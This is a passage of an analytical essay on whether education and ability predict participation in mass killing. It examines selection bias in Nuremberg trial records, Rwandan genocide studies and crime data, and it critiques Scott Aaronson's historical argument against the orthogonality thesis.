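The other accounts seem to rest on Ferencz's word too. *They Were All Chosen* (Gut, 2021), an excerpt from a biography of Ferencz, gives rank and education as the criteria, and the writer Andrew Nagorski reports the same explanation. Ferencz did not always mention education. He told War on the Rocks that he had proposed arresting the men in order of rank, and in Judicature's *Last living Nuremberg Trial prosecutor recalls his work on the Einsatzgruppen Trial* (2021) he talked about the shortage of seats. Decades later, he may have remembered the education criterion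 as more definite than it was, but he had no obvious reason to invent it.

Ferencz also had less freedom to choose than the phrase "most educated killers" suggests. He decided not to prosecute enlisted men, which ruled out most of the 3,000. James Taylor (2006), in *From Weimar to Nuremberg*, puts the number of officers serving at any one time at about 480. A defendant also had to be in custody, fit to stand trial and prominent in the captured documents. Ferencz remarked that choosing the defendants by lottery might have been almost as good.

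The defendants' backgrounds support this. Gut describes 22 of the 24, and about 13 of them seem to have studied at university. They include Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates, and Franz Six, who became a professor at 28. But Erich Naumann had left school at 16, and Paul Blobel had been a stonemason and carpenter. Thirteen out of 22 is 59%, slightly less than the two-thirds among the RSHA's leaders. A prosecutor who strongly preferred graduates and could choose freely among 480 officers could surely have found more.

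Still, even a mild preference for graduates would inflate their share of the defendants. If graduates were twice as likely as other officers to be tried, a group of defendants that was 59% graduates would have come from a pool with only 42%. Because Ferencz selected on education, nobody can use his defendants to show how educated the killers were. Earl's dissertation finds the defendants similar in age and education, and some of that similarity may come from the way the prosecution chose them.

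Prosecutors selected defendants even more directly for the other American trials at Nuremberg. Telford Taylor, the general in charge, wanted representative samples from the worst-offending groups, and 185 people were indicted across twelve trials. One trial dealt with doctors and another with leading figures in the judiciary, so every list that draws on these trials will include physicians and jurists. Such a list cannot be used to estimate how often physicians and jurists took part, because the prosecutors had gone looking for them.

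### Paperwork and biographers

Trials depend on documents, and officers wrote most of them. The Einsatzgruppen's reports went to Berlin and from there to about a hundred recipients. Ferencz found the names of commanders in them, and they were enough for him to prosecute a general almost without speaking to him. A private who had shot hundreds of people might never have appeared in them by name. Some documents even drew attention to a man's degree. When Wilhelm Kube, the German civilian ruler of Belarus, praised Eduard Strauch for his part in killing 55,000 Jews, he called him an extremely capable doctor of law.

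This had a lasting effect on what historians believed. Earl writes that they used to hold the Einsatzgruppen alone responsible for about a million murders, although Himmler had sent thousands of reinforcements from the police, the Waffen-SS and the army. Research on the local auxiliary police grew only after archives in the former Soviet Union opened. For decades, then, the best-known killers in the east came from units with unusually well-educated leaders, and historical accounts left out many of the less educated men who had helped them.

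Biographers also favor educated perpetrators. Gut spends several sentences on Six's academic career, though Six led a small advance unit that never reached Moscow. Blobel gets one sentence, though Gut calls him notorious for brutality even among these defendants. Arndt recounts that the judges were fascinated by Ohlendorf, a gentle and educated man whom they compared to Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde. Authors write about such men because it is puzzling that an educated person would commit murder, so a reader who finds ten of them in ten books has learned mainly what interests authors.

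### Mann's 1,581 biographies

The sociologist Michael Mann tried to get beyond famous cases by collecting as many as he could. His 2000 study covered 1,581 men and women, then the largest sample of Nazi perpetrators. Wilson Quarterly's *'Ordinary' Mass Murderers?* describes them as "presumed German war criminals", 95% of whom were men.

A large sample does not correct for which perpetrators were documented, because Mann could study only people whom someone had already identified. Mann (2012) says in *Nazis, II* that knowledge of individual perpetrators must rely quite heavily on testimony from postwar trials. If prosecutors were more likely to pursue certain kinds of people, a sample built largely on their work would have the same slant with 1,581 cases as with 24.

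Mann compared the perpetrators with Germans in general on some traits. He found that ethnic Germans from territories lost after the First World War and people from threatened border regions were overrepresented, and that Catholics were better represented than Protestants. In Reserve Police Battalion 101, 38% of the men belonged to the Nazi Party, which Mann puts at twice the rate among German men at the time. The ratio is only about 1.4 when compared with the earlier estimate that 27% of adult men joined at some point, but that estimate includes men who joined later.

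The closest he comes to a finding on education is one on occupation. Times Higher Education's *Bitter ideology united killers* (2001) reports that teachers, doctors, lawyers and police appeared in high numbers, and people from industry and agriculture far less often. Professionals may have been more willing to kill, but a state that is killing people also has more use for policemen and doctors than for farmhands, and the prosecutors at Nuremberg had singled out doctors and lawyers. Nor does occupation reliably show schooling, because a man could join the police without a degree.

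Mann's main finding was that about two-thirds of the group could loosely count as "real Nazis" before the war. Those who looked most like ordinary people were the women, the Sudeten Germans and the ethnic Germans from abroad whom the regime recruited only after the German army arrived. Most of the other 90% had some earlier Nazi record, and the proportion rose with rank. A third of the men with surviving prewar records had taken part in serious violence or had a reputation for fanaticism.

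That last figure may be inaccurate, because men who fought in the streets were more likely to end up in police files than men who lived quietly. If prewar records had survived for only half of the men, the true share who were violent or fanatical could be anywhere from a sixth to two-thirds. Similarly, ten of the 13 men from Battalion 101 whom courts convicted were party members, but membership may also have made a man easier to convict.

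Even so, Mann's results make it hard to believe that most perpetrators were indifferent clerks. But he thought the vast majority never imagined killing on such a scale until escalating violence had hardened them and the war had given them a justification. This fits Browning's account of people who come to believe in what they are doing.

Commitment and education both rose with rank, so the educated men at the top were often committed Nazis too. Selecting people for high rank can itself create an association between education and commitment, an effect called collider bias, so the pattern at the top doesn't show that the two went together among Germans in general.

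### What defendants said about themselves

Courts also shape the evidence about motives. Mann warns that war crimes defendants had strong reason to say they were afraid, obeyed orders or played only a minor role. Nobody admitted to enjoying the killing, and few liked to discuss their SS careers. Anyone who took this testimony at face value would conclude that ideology hardly mattered.

The Einsatzgruppen trial shows how far the testimony could stray from the facts. James Taylor points out that, by the defendants' own accounts, none of them had personally killed a Jew, although the four groups had killed more than 350 people for every member. The men could talk to one another in the prison yard, and their lawyers coordinated the defence. The defendants also submitted 549 affidavits, mostly from teachers, ministers, friends and colleagues who vouched for their characters. The court accepted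 these in place of live testimony, so nobody could cross-examine most of the writers.

James Taylor therefore gives more weight to admissions that could not have helped the men, and to what they said about their lives before 1933. Fourteen of the 22 who stood trial had joined the Nazi Party by the time Hitler took power, and five more joined that year. He concludes that Nazi beliefs, especially antisemitism, were their main motive. Earl, whose dissertation covers the same defendants, concludes that not all of them killed for ideological reasons. The trial record evidently contains so little evidence of motive that two careful readers can disagree about it.

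West German law gave later defendants an even stronger reason to hide their beliefs. When men from Battalion 101 went on trial in 1967, prosecutors could not use the country's 1954 genocide law because it did not apply to earlier acts. They had to charge the men with murder, which meant proving that the defendants had wanted to kill. Admitting that they hated their victims would have helped convict them, so it is little wonder, as James Taylor says, that they denied antisemitism.

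All of this probably makes the record understate hatred and overstate obedience. Some educated officials who look like careerists may have been better examples of able people with terrible final goals than their testimony suggests. This supports the possibility claim a little, but not the no-correlation claim, since less educated defendants had just as much reason to lie.

### The desk officials whom the courts missed

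Many of the best-educated perpetrators escaped trial, so we can't correct the record by assuming that trials always selected senior and educated defendants. Arndt writes that only ten RSHA members were defendants in the Einsatzgruppen trial. Earl also names ten, including Emil Haussmann, who killed himself before the trial began. Arndt adds that Ohlendorf was the only one of the ten to be executed, but this seems to be a mistake, because Earl's list includes Werner Braune, who was executed at Landsberg prison on the same night in June 1951.

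Most of the ten were on trial because they had also served in the field. This trial did not cover RSHA officials who had stayed in Berlin to draft orders. The Americans had chosen to concentrate on the Einsatzgruppen instead of holding the broader trial that might have included those officials.

West German courts did not make up for this. The need to prove intent presumably helped men who had worked at a distance, since someone who signed papers could more plausibly claim not to have cared about the outcome. Then a 1968 change in the law in effect shortened the time limit for prosecuting accessories to murder who had no base motive of their own. In many cases the shorter limit had already run out, so many desk officials could no longer be prosecuted. Meanwhile, ordinary policemen from Battalion 101 had to answer for shootings they had carried out themselves.

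A historian who relied on West German convictions could therefore underestimate how many perpetrators were educated, while one who relied on Nuremberg could overestimate it. Wildt's sample avoids this problem because he chose men by the posts they had held, whether or not they had ever come before a court.

### Which way the record leans

Suppose that, in the invented population where ability halves intent, historians learn of 90% of the able perpetrators but only 45% of the others. They will know of 18 able people and, on average, 3.6 others, so 83% of the known perpetrators will be able. They would find the same share with perfect records if ability had no effect on intent. If they instead learn of only half of the able perpetrators and all of the others, the share falls to 56%. A two-to-one bias in the records can therefore hide or exaggerate a substantial moral effect of ability, depending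 on which group the records favor.

Lists of famous cases very probably make perpetrators look more educated than they were. Able people are more likely to succeed where the harm takes skill, Ferencz says he looked for educated defendants, and authors prefer them too. For the Holocaust as a whole, the direction of the bias is unclear, because nobody seems to have compared the number of educated desk officials the courts missed with the number of less educated shooters who never appeared in any file.

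Part of the bias should be measurable. Ferencz's team compiled a fairly complete roster of Einsatzgruppen officers and sent it to the Allied prisoner-of-war camps. If enough of those officers' personnel files survive, a historian could compare the schooling of the 24 Ferencz indicted with that of the hundreds he did not.

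## Studies that compare perpetrators with other people

Rwanda has lists of people who lived beside the killers and did not join them, which the German records lack. In April 1994, after assassins killed the president, Hutu extremists seized power and set out to exterminate the country's Tutsi minority. In about a hundred days, soldiers, policemen, militias and ordinary villagers killed between 507,000 and 850,000 people. McDoom (2013) estimates in *Who killed in Rwanda's genocide?* that about one in five Hutu men committed violence, and the rest are the comparison group.

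The ordinary killers of Rwanda also went through very little selection. An SS office or a terrorist group picks its members, but Rwandan broadcasters invited everyone on the radio to take part, and the usual weapons were tools that farmers already owned. If educated men were more or less likely than their neighbours to kill, a recruiter's preferences are unlikely to be the reason.

### Identifying the killers

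Most of the evidence comes from gacaca, the local courts in which Rwandan communities tried their own members. Each community listed everyone who had lived there in April 1994 and then recorded accusations in three categories. The first covered planners, leaders, rapists and especially zealous murderers (77,420 accused), the second other killers and attackers (430,552), and the third looters (309,645). These figures come from *Local Economic Conditions and Participation in the Rwandan Genocide* (Friedman, 2013).

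About 508,000 people were accused of crimes in the first two categories, but between 229,069 and 234,155 were convicted of violence, as Grabmeier (2022) reports in *Research shows middle-aged men led the violence in 1994 genocide in Rwanda*. Some accusations were false, and some killers were never accused because no one who could accuse them survived.

In 2002 the political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 prisoners in 15 prisons for the best-known survey of the killers, which did not rely on gacaca. Most were chosen at random from those who had pleaded guilty and been sentenced, because such men had less reason to lie than prisoners awaiting trial. But Straus (2004), in *How many perpetrators were there in the Rwandan genocide?*, warns that this method tends to miss the worst killers, because many of them had died, fled to Congo or gone before the international tribunal in Tanzania,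 and hardened killers seldom confessed.

Straus later concluded that "Rwanda's killers were ordinary in all but the crimes they committed". His interviews with prisoners are good evidence about how villagers came to join attacks. But the sample included no non-killers, so calling the prisoners ordinary depends on comparing them with people outside it. His conclusion also doesn't extend to the organisers the sample missed.

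### Verwimp's farm households

*An Economic Profile of Peasant Perpetrators of Genocide* (Verwimp, 2003) compares perpetrators with other people using an agricultural survey from before the genocide in Rwanda. Between 1989 and 1992, the survey recorded the schooling, land and income of 1,248 rural households. The economist Philip Verwimp retrieved the original questionnaires from a government archive and in 2000 set out to trace 352 of the households in three prefectures. His research assistants learned what had happened to 340 of them. They asked the families, or their neighbours and local officials where that was safer, whether each member had been a perpetrator, a thief, an innocent or a protector of Tutsi.

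The study identified 59 (12.8%) of 461 Hutu men and boys over the age of 12 as perpetrators. The table leaves out 26 people whose schooling is unknown, one of whom was a perpetrator.

| Schooling | Men and boys | Perpetrators | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 156 | 21 | 13% |
| Some primary | 208 | 22 | 11% |
| Completed primary | 57 | 10 | 18% |
| Beyond primary | 14 | 5 | 36% |

Of those who had at least finished primary school, 21% took part, compared with 12% of the rest. If schooling made people less likely to take part, one would expect the opposite, but the numbers are small. If the assistants had wrongly classed three of the 15 better-schooled perpetrators, the correct share would be 17%, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The 36% in the last row is based on five men, and the true rate for such men could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 65%.

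Age may explain part of the gap. The sample includes 63 pupils and students, and the chance of taking part peaked at about age 38. Boys still at primary school count as having only some primary education, which probably lowers the rate in that row. When Verwimp allowed for age, income and land, literacy made no clear difference. His best estimate is that it cut the odds of taking part by about a fifth, but the margin of error runs from a 60% cut to a 50% increase. Literacy is a lower bar than finishing primary school, so finishing primary school could still account for some of the gap in the table.

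Work away from the family farm predicted participation much better. Perpetrators made up 8% of the men with no such work, 20% of those who laboured on other people's farms and 28% of those with jobs outside agriculture. The nearly landless and the landlords were both overrepresented among perpetrators. Verwimp suggests that the poor hoped to gain land and feared the powerful, while the better-off held jobs that depended on the regime's favour. If so, schooling could have raised participation by leading to such jobs, without changing anyone's values.

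The original survey left out households with no land. The militias are often said to have recruited landless young men in the towns, and including them would probably have raised the figures for the least schooled.

### Killers and their neighbours in Tare

McDoom (2011), in *It's Who You Know*, compared men from one rural community, Tare, in the south-west. He drew 37 convicted participants at random from the list of perpetrators and 79 non-participants from the list of residents, and asked them all about their schooling and their ties to other villagers before the genocide. The two groups' characteristics can be compared, but their sizes don't show how many men in Tare took part, because he sampled each group separately.

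Years of schooling made almost no difference. In the simplest of his models, each extra year multiplied the odds of being a participant by 1.02, and across all thirteen models the figure for convicted men stayed between 0.90 and 1.05, never clearly different from 1. But the sample is too small to rule out a large effect in either direction. The standard error in the simplest model implies a plausible range of about 0.89 to 1.17 per year, so six extra years of schooling could do anything from halving the odds to multiplying them by two and a half.

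The models may also leave out some of schooling's effect, because they compare men with the same number of social ties. If school made a man better known, and being better known made others more likely to recruit him, the estimate for schooling would not include that part of the effect.

Convicted men reported nearly 20 connections to people on a list of 30 villagers, and the others reported 13 (a man could have several connections to the same person). A man's odds of taking part rose by 73% for each blood relative on the list who had taken part and fell by 43% for each one who had not. McDoom reads this result as evidence of influence because people don't choose their relatives. Two friends who both killed might simply have had similar values, since friends choose each other partly because they are alike. McDoom's reading seems reasonable, though brothers grow up in the same home and may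 share values for that reason.

His later study covers all 3,426 residents of Tare and maps their homes. A man's odds of taking part rose by 4% for each percentage-point increase in the share of convicted perpetrators among his neighbours within 100 metres. The study has no data on individual schooling, so it can't test whether education mattered. But the finding about neighbours weakens the assumption that participation reveals a man's final goals, meaning what he wanted for its own sake. If a farmer would have stayed at home had he lived on the next hill, his participation is better evidence about his neighbours than about those goals.

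### Communes with more educated people

The largest study seems to have found something different. Friedman matched the gacaca accusations to the 1991 census for all 145 communes, Rwanda's districts at the time. The number of people accused averaged 14% of the Hutu population. In communes where Hutu education was one standard deviation higher, the figure was 2.5 percentage points higher, or about 1,125 more people in a typical commune. In *Why ordinary people kill*, Wahutu mentions that the sociologist Hollie Nyseth Brehm similarly found that violence was often worse in areas where many people were educated.

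This does not show that educated people were more likely to kill, as an invented example with two communes of 1,000 men illustrates.

| | Commune A | Commune B |
|---|---|---|
| Educated men | 100 | 300 |
| Share of educated men who took part | 5% | 10% |
| Share of other men who took part | 10% | 20% |
| Total participants | 95 | 170 |

In both communes, educated men are half as likely as others to take part. Yet the better-educated commune has almost twice as many participants, because something else about it made everyone there more violent. Statisticians call the error of inferring individual behaviour from such totals the ecological fallacy. Friedman warns about it and says her results don't show that the most educated people in an area are the most likely to fight.

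Her results on employment show that the danger is real. Communes where more Hutu had formal jobs had fewer participants, but Verwimp found that men who earned money off the farm were more likely to take part. The two studies measured work differently, but both findings could be true. Where jobs are plentiful, all residents may hope for a decent living, while the men who hold the jobs may owe them to the authorities organising the killing.

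Friedman thinks education may have raised expectations that the economy then failed to meet. In support of this, the schooling of Hutu without formal jobs predicted participation better than the schooling of Hutu who had such jobs, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance even by a lenient standard. If she is right, education contributed to the violence in places where it did not lead to formal jobs. That would reflect Rwanda's labour market, and would not tell us whether able people have better or worse values than others.

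### The organisers

Ten residents of Tare told McDoom that seven men had been especially influential in drawing others into the violence. Six of these local leaders were rural notables, and as a group they were older, richer and better educated than the average participant. The most important had been a police commissioner and an army officer, chaired a political party in the commune and held a salaried job with an international organisation. The seventh was a former soldier who acted as his bodyguard.

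So in Tare, as in the RSHA, schooling rose with rank. Whether notables were especially willing to take part depends on how many of them lived there. If there were 25, the six organisers would be 24% of them, and 24% of all Tare's adult Hutu men were implicated in the killing. Notables would then have taken part at the same rate as other men, and their standing would have determined only their role. If there were ten, notables were far more likely than other men to be involved.

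Verwimp describes a comparison that suggests the answer varied from place to place. The political scientist Timothy Longman studied the communes of Kirinda and Biguhu before and after the genocide. In Kirinda, the local elite had ruled in an authoritarian and self-serving way, and in 1994 it organised a mob to kill the Tutsi in an attempt to restore its authority. In Biguhu, where the elite had cooperated with the population, few people took part and the violence came from outside. Two communes are too few to establish a rule, but they show that local elites in the same country at the same time could behave very differently.

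Less is known about the national leaders. Science News quotes the political scientist Cyanne Loyle as saying that the genocide's most prolific figures have escaped both the law and scientific study, since researchers have interviewed only a handful of those who orchestrated it. The gacaca records don't help much either, because their first category groups organisers with rapists and unusually zealous killers.

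### Terrorists, rebels and rioters

The relationship between education and violence varies with the kind of violence. In 2003, the economists Alan Krueger and Jitka Malečková found that neither poverty nor low education predicted who took part in terrorism, according to Friedman's review of the research. Claude Berrebi found in 2007 that people with more education and higher incomes were more likely to belong to terrorist organisations. Bueno De Mesquita's screening model shows that both results could occur because groups choose their ablest volunteers, so they are weak evidence about who was willing to take part.

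Groups with less demanding standards seem to attract different kinds of people. Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein found that income and literacy did predict who fought in Sierra Leone's civil war, and that those who joined voluntarily tended to have few other options. Alexandra Scacco compared 174 participants in Nigeria's Christian–Muslim riots of 2001 with 530 people who had stayed out of them. Poverty was linked to rioting only when she measured it by how poor people felt, and only in combination with their social connections. On average, rioters knew 14 other rioters, while non-rioters knew five. According to McDoom, a review of the American race riots of the 1960s found that none of the seven social and economic traits it examined was a reliable predictor.

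Across these cases, education has no consistent relationship with participation in organised violence. A strong, general effect on willingness to take part should have produced one, but differences in how each group recruited could hide a weaker effect.

### Ordinary crime and the chance of being caught

The relation is much clearer for ordinary crime. People who score higher on intelligence tests generally commit less recorded crime and less violence. This is probably the best statistical evidence that ability goes with better behaviour, and people often cite it against the claim that intelligence and values are independent. Whether it is evidence about values depends on the strength of three objections.

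Most obviously, able offenders may be better at not getting caught. Suppose 4% of able people and 4% of everyone else commit violent crimes, but only a quarter of the able offenders are caught and convicted, compared with half of the others. Court records would show rates of 1% and 2%, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that able people were half as violent.

The more often people offend, the harder it is for them to avoid ever being convicted. Suppose an able offender has a 10% chance of conviction for each offence and a less able one has a 20% chance. After one offence, the able offender is half as likely to have a conviction. After five, the chances are 41% and 67%, and after ten they are 65% and 89%, so the able offender is almost three-quarters as likely to have one. Evasion could therefore explain a large gap in convictions among persistent offenders only if the able ones were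 much better at escaping the police. Anonymous surveys that ask people what they have done don't depend on who gets caught, although clever people may also be more careful about what they admit.

In Rwanda, the detection objection has the opposite effect. Groups killed in public, often in front of neighbours who knew them, so cunning could do little to hide a killer. Status could still help a man afterwards, and McDoom notes that defendants might intimidate witnesses or win over judges. He guarded against this by checking the official records against lists drawn up by confessed perpetrators in prison. Verwimp's assistants relied on what families, neighbours and officials would tell them, and people may have been more afraid to name an influential man. If better-schooled killers did escape notice, more than 21% of better-schooled people took part, and the case that schooling protects against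 taking part is even weaker.

### Having more to lose

A second objection is that able people may behave well because they have more to lose by committing crimes. A lawyer and an unemployed man might be equally tempted to hit someone in a bar, but a conviction could end the lawyer's career. If the lawyer walks away for that reason, his restraint shows foresight, but it doesn't show that he cares about the person he wanted to hit.

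Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing people with similar jobs and incomes, but ability helps people get those jobs, so the comparison may remove part of the effect they want to measure. Anonymous choices about sharing money with a stranger would be a better test because nobody can punish or reward the person choosing, although giving away a small sum is very different from refusing to kill.

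A state that orders a massacre provides a harsher test because it reverses the usual incentives. Rwandan officials gave hungry, jobless young men food, drink and small payments, and promised farmers the fields of murdered Tutsi. Businessmen and members of the local elite could expect houses, vehicles or control of a small firm. People with good peacetime jobs therefore had a reason to join in, and they risked losing those jobs if they displeased the authorities. Able people's restraint should have survived this change if it came mainly from concern for others, and disappeared if it came mainly from prudence.

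The Rwandan data show little sign of restraint among the better schooled. Verwimp's figures show them taking part more often than others, and McDoom's show no difference. This favours the view that much of the good behaviour of able people in peacetime is prudence, but it is far from proof. Schooling is a crude measure of ability, and a man who cared deeply about his Tutsi neighbours might still have joined a mob because he was afraid of it.

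### Crimes that the state orders

The third objection is that criminal records leave out atrocities committed on behalf of a state, at least while that state lasts. This omission matters more because the people who commit such atrocities seem to differ from ordinary criminals. Of the Rwandans who took part in the genocide, 88% were men, with an average age of 34, and most were probably married. Nyseth Brehm, who now publishes as Hollie Nyseth Nzitatira, told Grabmeier that these were not the people one would expect to be violent based on theories of crime. In Tare, being the head of a household multiplied a man's odds of taking part by at least six, although family responsibilities are usually thought to keep men out of trouble.

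If age and marriage, which usually make people less likely to commit crimes, can stop doing so when the state asks them to kill, the same might be true of intelligence. So even a very large study of peacetime convictions can't show whether intelligent people are less likely to take part in genocide.

### How strong a link the data allow

For ordinary violence, higher ability is associated with better conduct. It is still unclear how far this association reflects final values, because prudence and evading detection would each produce a similar one.

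Among the rank and file of a genocide, the evidence is consistent with no link between schooling and participation, or a weak link in either direction. It is strong evidence against the idea that a few years of school greatly reduce the odds of taking part. In Verwimp's sample, finishing primary school was associated with about twice the odds of taking part, with a margin of error from roughly no difference to almost four times the odds.

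Ability could matter more than the results for schooling suggest. Suppose that each standard deviation of ability halved a man's odds of killing, and that schooling and ability correlated at 0.5, as assumed earlier for Germany. If schooling had no effect of its own, each standard deviation of schooling would then cut the odds by only about 30%. If a standard deviation were three years of school in Tare, each year would multiply the odds by 0.89, which is at the edge of the range estimated in McDoom's simplest model. A fairly strong effect of ability could therefore have gone almost unnoticed. The correlation may have been even lower in rural Rwanda, where getting to school depended heavily on family and money.

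The data don't support any estimate for organisers, because nobody seems to have counted the equally educated people who didn't take part. Yet organisers most resemble the people on lists of educated perpetrators. Hardly any of the farmers in Verwimp's sample had gone beyond primary school, so even a precise result for them would be weak evidence about men with doctorates.

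## The claim that the ablest people opposed Nazism

Studies of Rwandan farmers can't show how exceptional ability affects people's values. In his 2023 blog post *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson looks for an answer in the history of Nazi Germany. He thinks the ablest people there mostly despised Nazism, and that this counts against value-independence.

### Aaronson's argument

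Aaronson admits that some Nazis had doctorates and prestigious chairs, but says they were "mostly mediocrities" who resented first-rate colleagues such as Max Planck, the founder of quantum theory, and the mathematician David Hilbert. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of very few exceptions. The Allies had scientists such as Leo Szilard, John von Neumann and Alan Turing. He therefore calls the Second World War a "civilization-scale test" of the orthogonality thesis. He says the more moral side won partly because its morality attracted smarter and more thoughtful people.

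He does not deny that a superintelligence could care only about making paperclips, and he says some people with IQs of 180 care mostly about heroin. But he thinks someone usually has to work to separate intelligence from good goals that completely. He rejects only what he calls the practical version of the orthogonality thesis, and says that at most he believes in a "Pretty Large Angle Thesis". Orthogonal axes meet at 90 degrees, and he thinks the real angle is large but small enough that intelligence tends to go with good goals.

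Aaronson also argues that anyone who accepts the practical version can't regard education as a means of moral improvement, but education could improve most people's conduct without changing what anyone wants for its own sake. For example, someone who already cares about children will treat them better after learning what harms them, though someone who doesn't care may not.

Aaronson's remark about mediocrities has a base-rate problem, because nearly all professors are mediocre by the standard of Planck and Hilbert. Suppose that 20 of a country's 1,000 professors are first-rate, and that 55% of professors join the ruling party whatever their ability. The party would have 11 first-rate professors and 539 others, so 98% of its professors would be mediocre. Nine first-rate professors would have stayed out, enough for an impressive list of opponents. Aaronson needs evidence that first-rate professors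 joined at a lower rate than their colleagues, and neither a list of mediocre members nor a list of eminent opponents can show that.

### Who was free to join

Many of the great scientists who left Germany could not have joined the Nazi Party. As Grüttner and Kinas explain in *Die Vertreibung von Wissenschaftlern aus den deutschen Universitäten 1933–1945*, a single Jewish grandparent made a person "non-Aryan" under the 1933 law that purged the civil service. They cite an early count in which Berlin's university had lost 32% of its teachers by April 1936 and Tübingen's less than 2%. They think such differences reflect how willing each university had been to employ outsiders before 1933. The gap is therefore poor evidence that moral insight was more common in Berlin.

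The same problem affects the scientists on Aaronson's list of Allied talent. Szilard, von Neumann, Lise Meitner and Stanislaw Ulam came from Jewish families, Niels Bohr and Hans Bethe had Jewish mothers, and Enrico Fermi had a Jewish wife. Fermi joined Italy's Fascist Party in 1929 and left the country only in 1938, after new race laws threatened his family.

The best figures are for chemistry. The historian of science Ute Deichmann (1995), in *Die Vertreibung jüdischer Chemiker und die Forschungsforderung in der Chemie an Universitäten*, gave preliminary results from a study of 750 academic chemists. Of 530 who held posts just before the Nazis took control, 131 lost their jobs, emigrated or both. The regime dismissed 116 of them, at least 75% of whom were "non-Aryan". It therefore dismissed at most 29 for other reasons, and some of those had Jewish wives. The other 15 emigrated without being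 dismissed. Even if all 44 had acted on principle, they would be only a tenth of the chemists whom the race laws did not exclude. The rest, about 400 people, stayed. Some chemists may also have moved to industry for political reasons, but Deichmann did not yet know how many.

Other scientists cited the emigrant chemists 2.4 times as often as those who stayed, so Germany did lose many of its ablest. But this difference reflects whom the regime expelled, and it is very weak evidence about how ability affects political judgement. The emigrants may have been better scientists partly because universities had held Jewish candidates to a higher standard.

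A fairer test would look at people who could have profited from the purge. Universities soon filled the vacant chemistry posts, and Deichmann says rapid promotions secured the loyalty of many young academics. The one exception she names is the pharmacologist Otto Krayer, who in June 1933 turned down a chair in Düsseldorf because the regime had just driven out its Jewish holder. He told the minister that excluding Jewish scientists was an injustice, and the government immediately dismissed him. Krayer was certainly able, and later became a professor at Harvard. But the men who accepted such chairs were presumably able too, and Krayer described his sense of injustice as "innate to the structure of my personality".

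### Party membership among professors

Party membership allows a comparison among people who were mostly free to choose whether to join. The table combines Deichmann's figure for chemists with one for biologists from an H-Net review (1996) of her book *Biologists under Hitler*. The other two figures come from Kiel University's account of its own professors and Rüdiger Hachtmann's review of Michael Grüttner's history of the universities.

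| Group | Share in the Nazi Party |
|---|---|
| Biologists who stayed in Germany | 53% |
| Chemists who applied for state research grants | 57% (from 1940) |
| Professors at Kiel, 1932–42 | 60% |
| Scholars appointed to chairs in 1937 and 1938 | 47% |

On the estimate used earlier, about 27% of adult German men joined the party, so these scholars joined at roughly twice that rate. The Kiel figure may be too low because it includes professors whom the regime expelled. If Kiel lost 12% of its professors, the same share as it lost of its teaching staff overall, about 68% of the remaining professors joined.

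These rates show that the ability to become a professor did not keep people out of the party. They do not show that professors were keener on Nazism than other men, because professors had more to gain by joining. At Kiel, membership rose from 19 to 81 in 1933, when many saw joining as a career opportunity, and from 1939 new civil servants had to be members. Blum and de Bromhead (2019), in *Upward mobility of Nazi party members during the Third Reich*, found a similar pattern outside the universities. Members of Nazi organisations climbed further socially than other people, but mainly because the organisations attracted people who were already rising.

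None of the four figures separates first-rate scholars from the rest. Deichmann had the data to do so, because she recorded both party membership and citations, but her 1995 report compares citations only between emigrants and those who stayed. She did find that in organic and inorganic chemistry, party members received clearly less grant money than their numbers would suggest. The Nobel laureate Max Perutz says in *Unseeded players* (Times Higher Education, 1996) that merit largely decided who got grants in biology. If that was also true in chemistry, party members may have been slightly weaker scientists on average. But seniority could also explain the gap, if senior professors had larger grants and less need to join the party. In physical chemistry, members received more than their numbers would suggest, but grants there were a poor guide to merit. Peter Thiessen, who controlled them,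 awarded himself 71% of the field's money in 1945.

### Reputations before and after 1933

A fair test would also have to rank scientists before anyone knew their politics. The Nobel Prize provides such a ranking for Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, who won it for physics in 1905 and 1919. Both publicly praised Hitler in 1924, while he was in prison, and both later campaigned for an "Aryan" physics. By then they were probably past their best and resentful of Einstein, but Aaronson's claim becomes hard to refute if laureates can be counted as mediocre because they were resentful.

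Other cases support either side. Ludwig Bieberbach, whose pure mathematics is still well known, embraced Nazism after Hitler took power and promoted "Aryan mathematics". Konrad Lorenz, a founder of modern research on animal behaviour, joined the party in 1938 and lectured for its race-policy office. On the other side, Erwin Schrödinger, who was not Jewish, gave up his Berlin chair in 1933 because he disliked the regime, and the Nobel laureate Max von Laue stayed but openly defended Einstein's physics. Karl von Frisch, who shared the 1973 Nobel Prize with Lorenz, hardly had Lorenz's choice, because Nazi students and teachers attacked him for being unable to prove that one of his grandmothers was "Aryan".

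Planck is a less clear example than Aaronson suggests. *Collaborative relations and irresponsible purity* (Walker, 2024) reviews the work of the historian Herbert Mehrtens, who described Planck as loyal to the Nazi state and careful to accommodate himself to it. Neither Planck nor Heisenberg joined the party, and both went on working in state-supported science, yet Aaronson counts Planck as an opponent and Heisenberg as an exception. Planck may well have felt more contempt for the Nazis in private. But if private contempt counts as opposition, it has to count for ordinary professors too, and there is little biographical evidence of what most of them felt.

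Later writers also had reasons to separate good science from Nazism. Walker says that postwar memoirs and admiring biographies often drew a sharp line between "Nazis" and serious scientists, which let the profession present science as untouched by the regime. Political disputes can even change what scientists think of a colleague's work. One scientist had helped to write a critical history of a research institute. Mehrtens saw the institute's head, who had until then thought him a good scientist, warn him that someone who spent his time this way could hardly be one.

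Forgetting can also distort the comparison. Emil Julius Gumbel, a mathematician and pacifist, published statistics on right-wing violence in the Weimar Republic and went into exile. According to Walker's account of Mehrtens, mathematicians have largely forgotten him, partly because they did not consider his mathematics profound enough. If we remember only the opponents who were great scientists, opponents will look more able than they were.

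The earliest judgements don't support Aaronson's claim. In 1946 Max Weinreich published *Hitler's Professors*, a study of scholars who had served the regime. In a passage quoted by the World Socialist Web Site (2017), he said that most of them were "of long and high standing" and that some were world famous. Weinreich may have picked prominent names, so this doesn't settle how able Nazi professors were on average, but he had no wish to flatter them. Aaronson says he would have expected the philosopher Martin Heidegger to become a Nazi even without knowing that he did, but hindsight makes that prediction easy ninety years later.

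### The war as a test

The Allied victory is weak evidence about ability and values, because the Allies had far more people, oil and industry than Germany. Hachtmann adds that they also had greater scientific potential. Suppose these resources alone gave them an 80% chance of winning, and able people's preference for the better side would have raised it to 90%. The victory would then favour Aaronson's account by a likelihood ratio of about 1.13, moving an undecided reader from 50% to 53%. The winning side also included Stalin's Soviet Union, which did much of the fighting against Germany.

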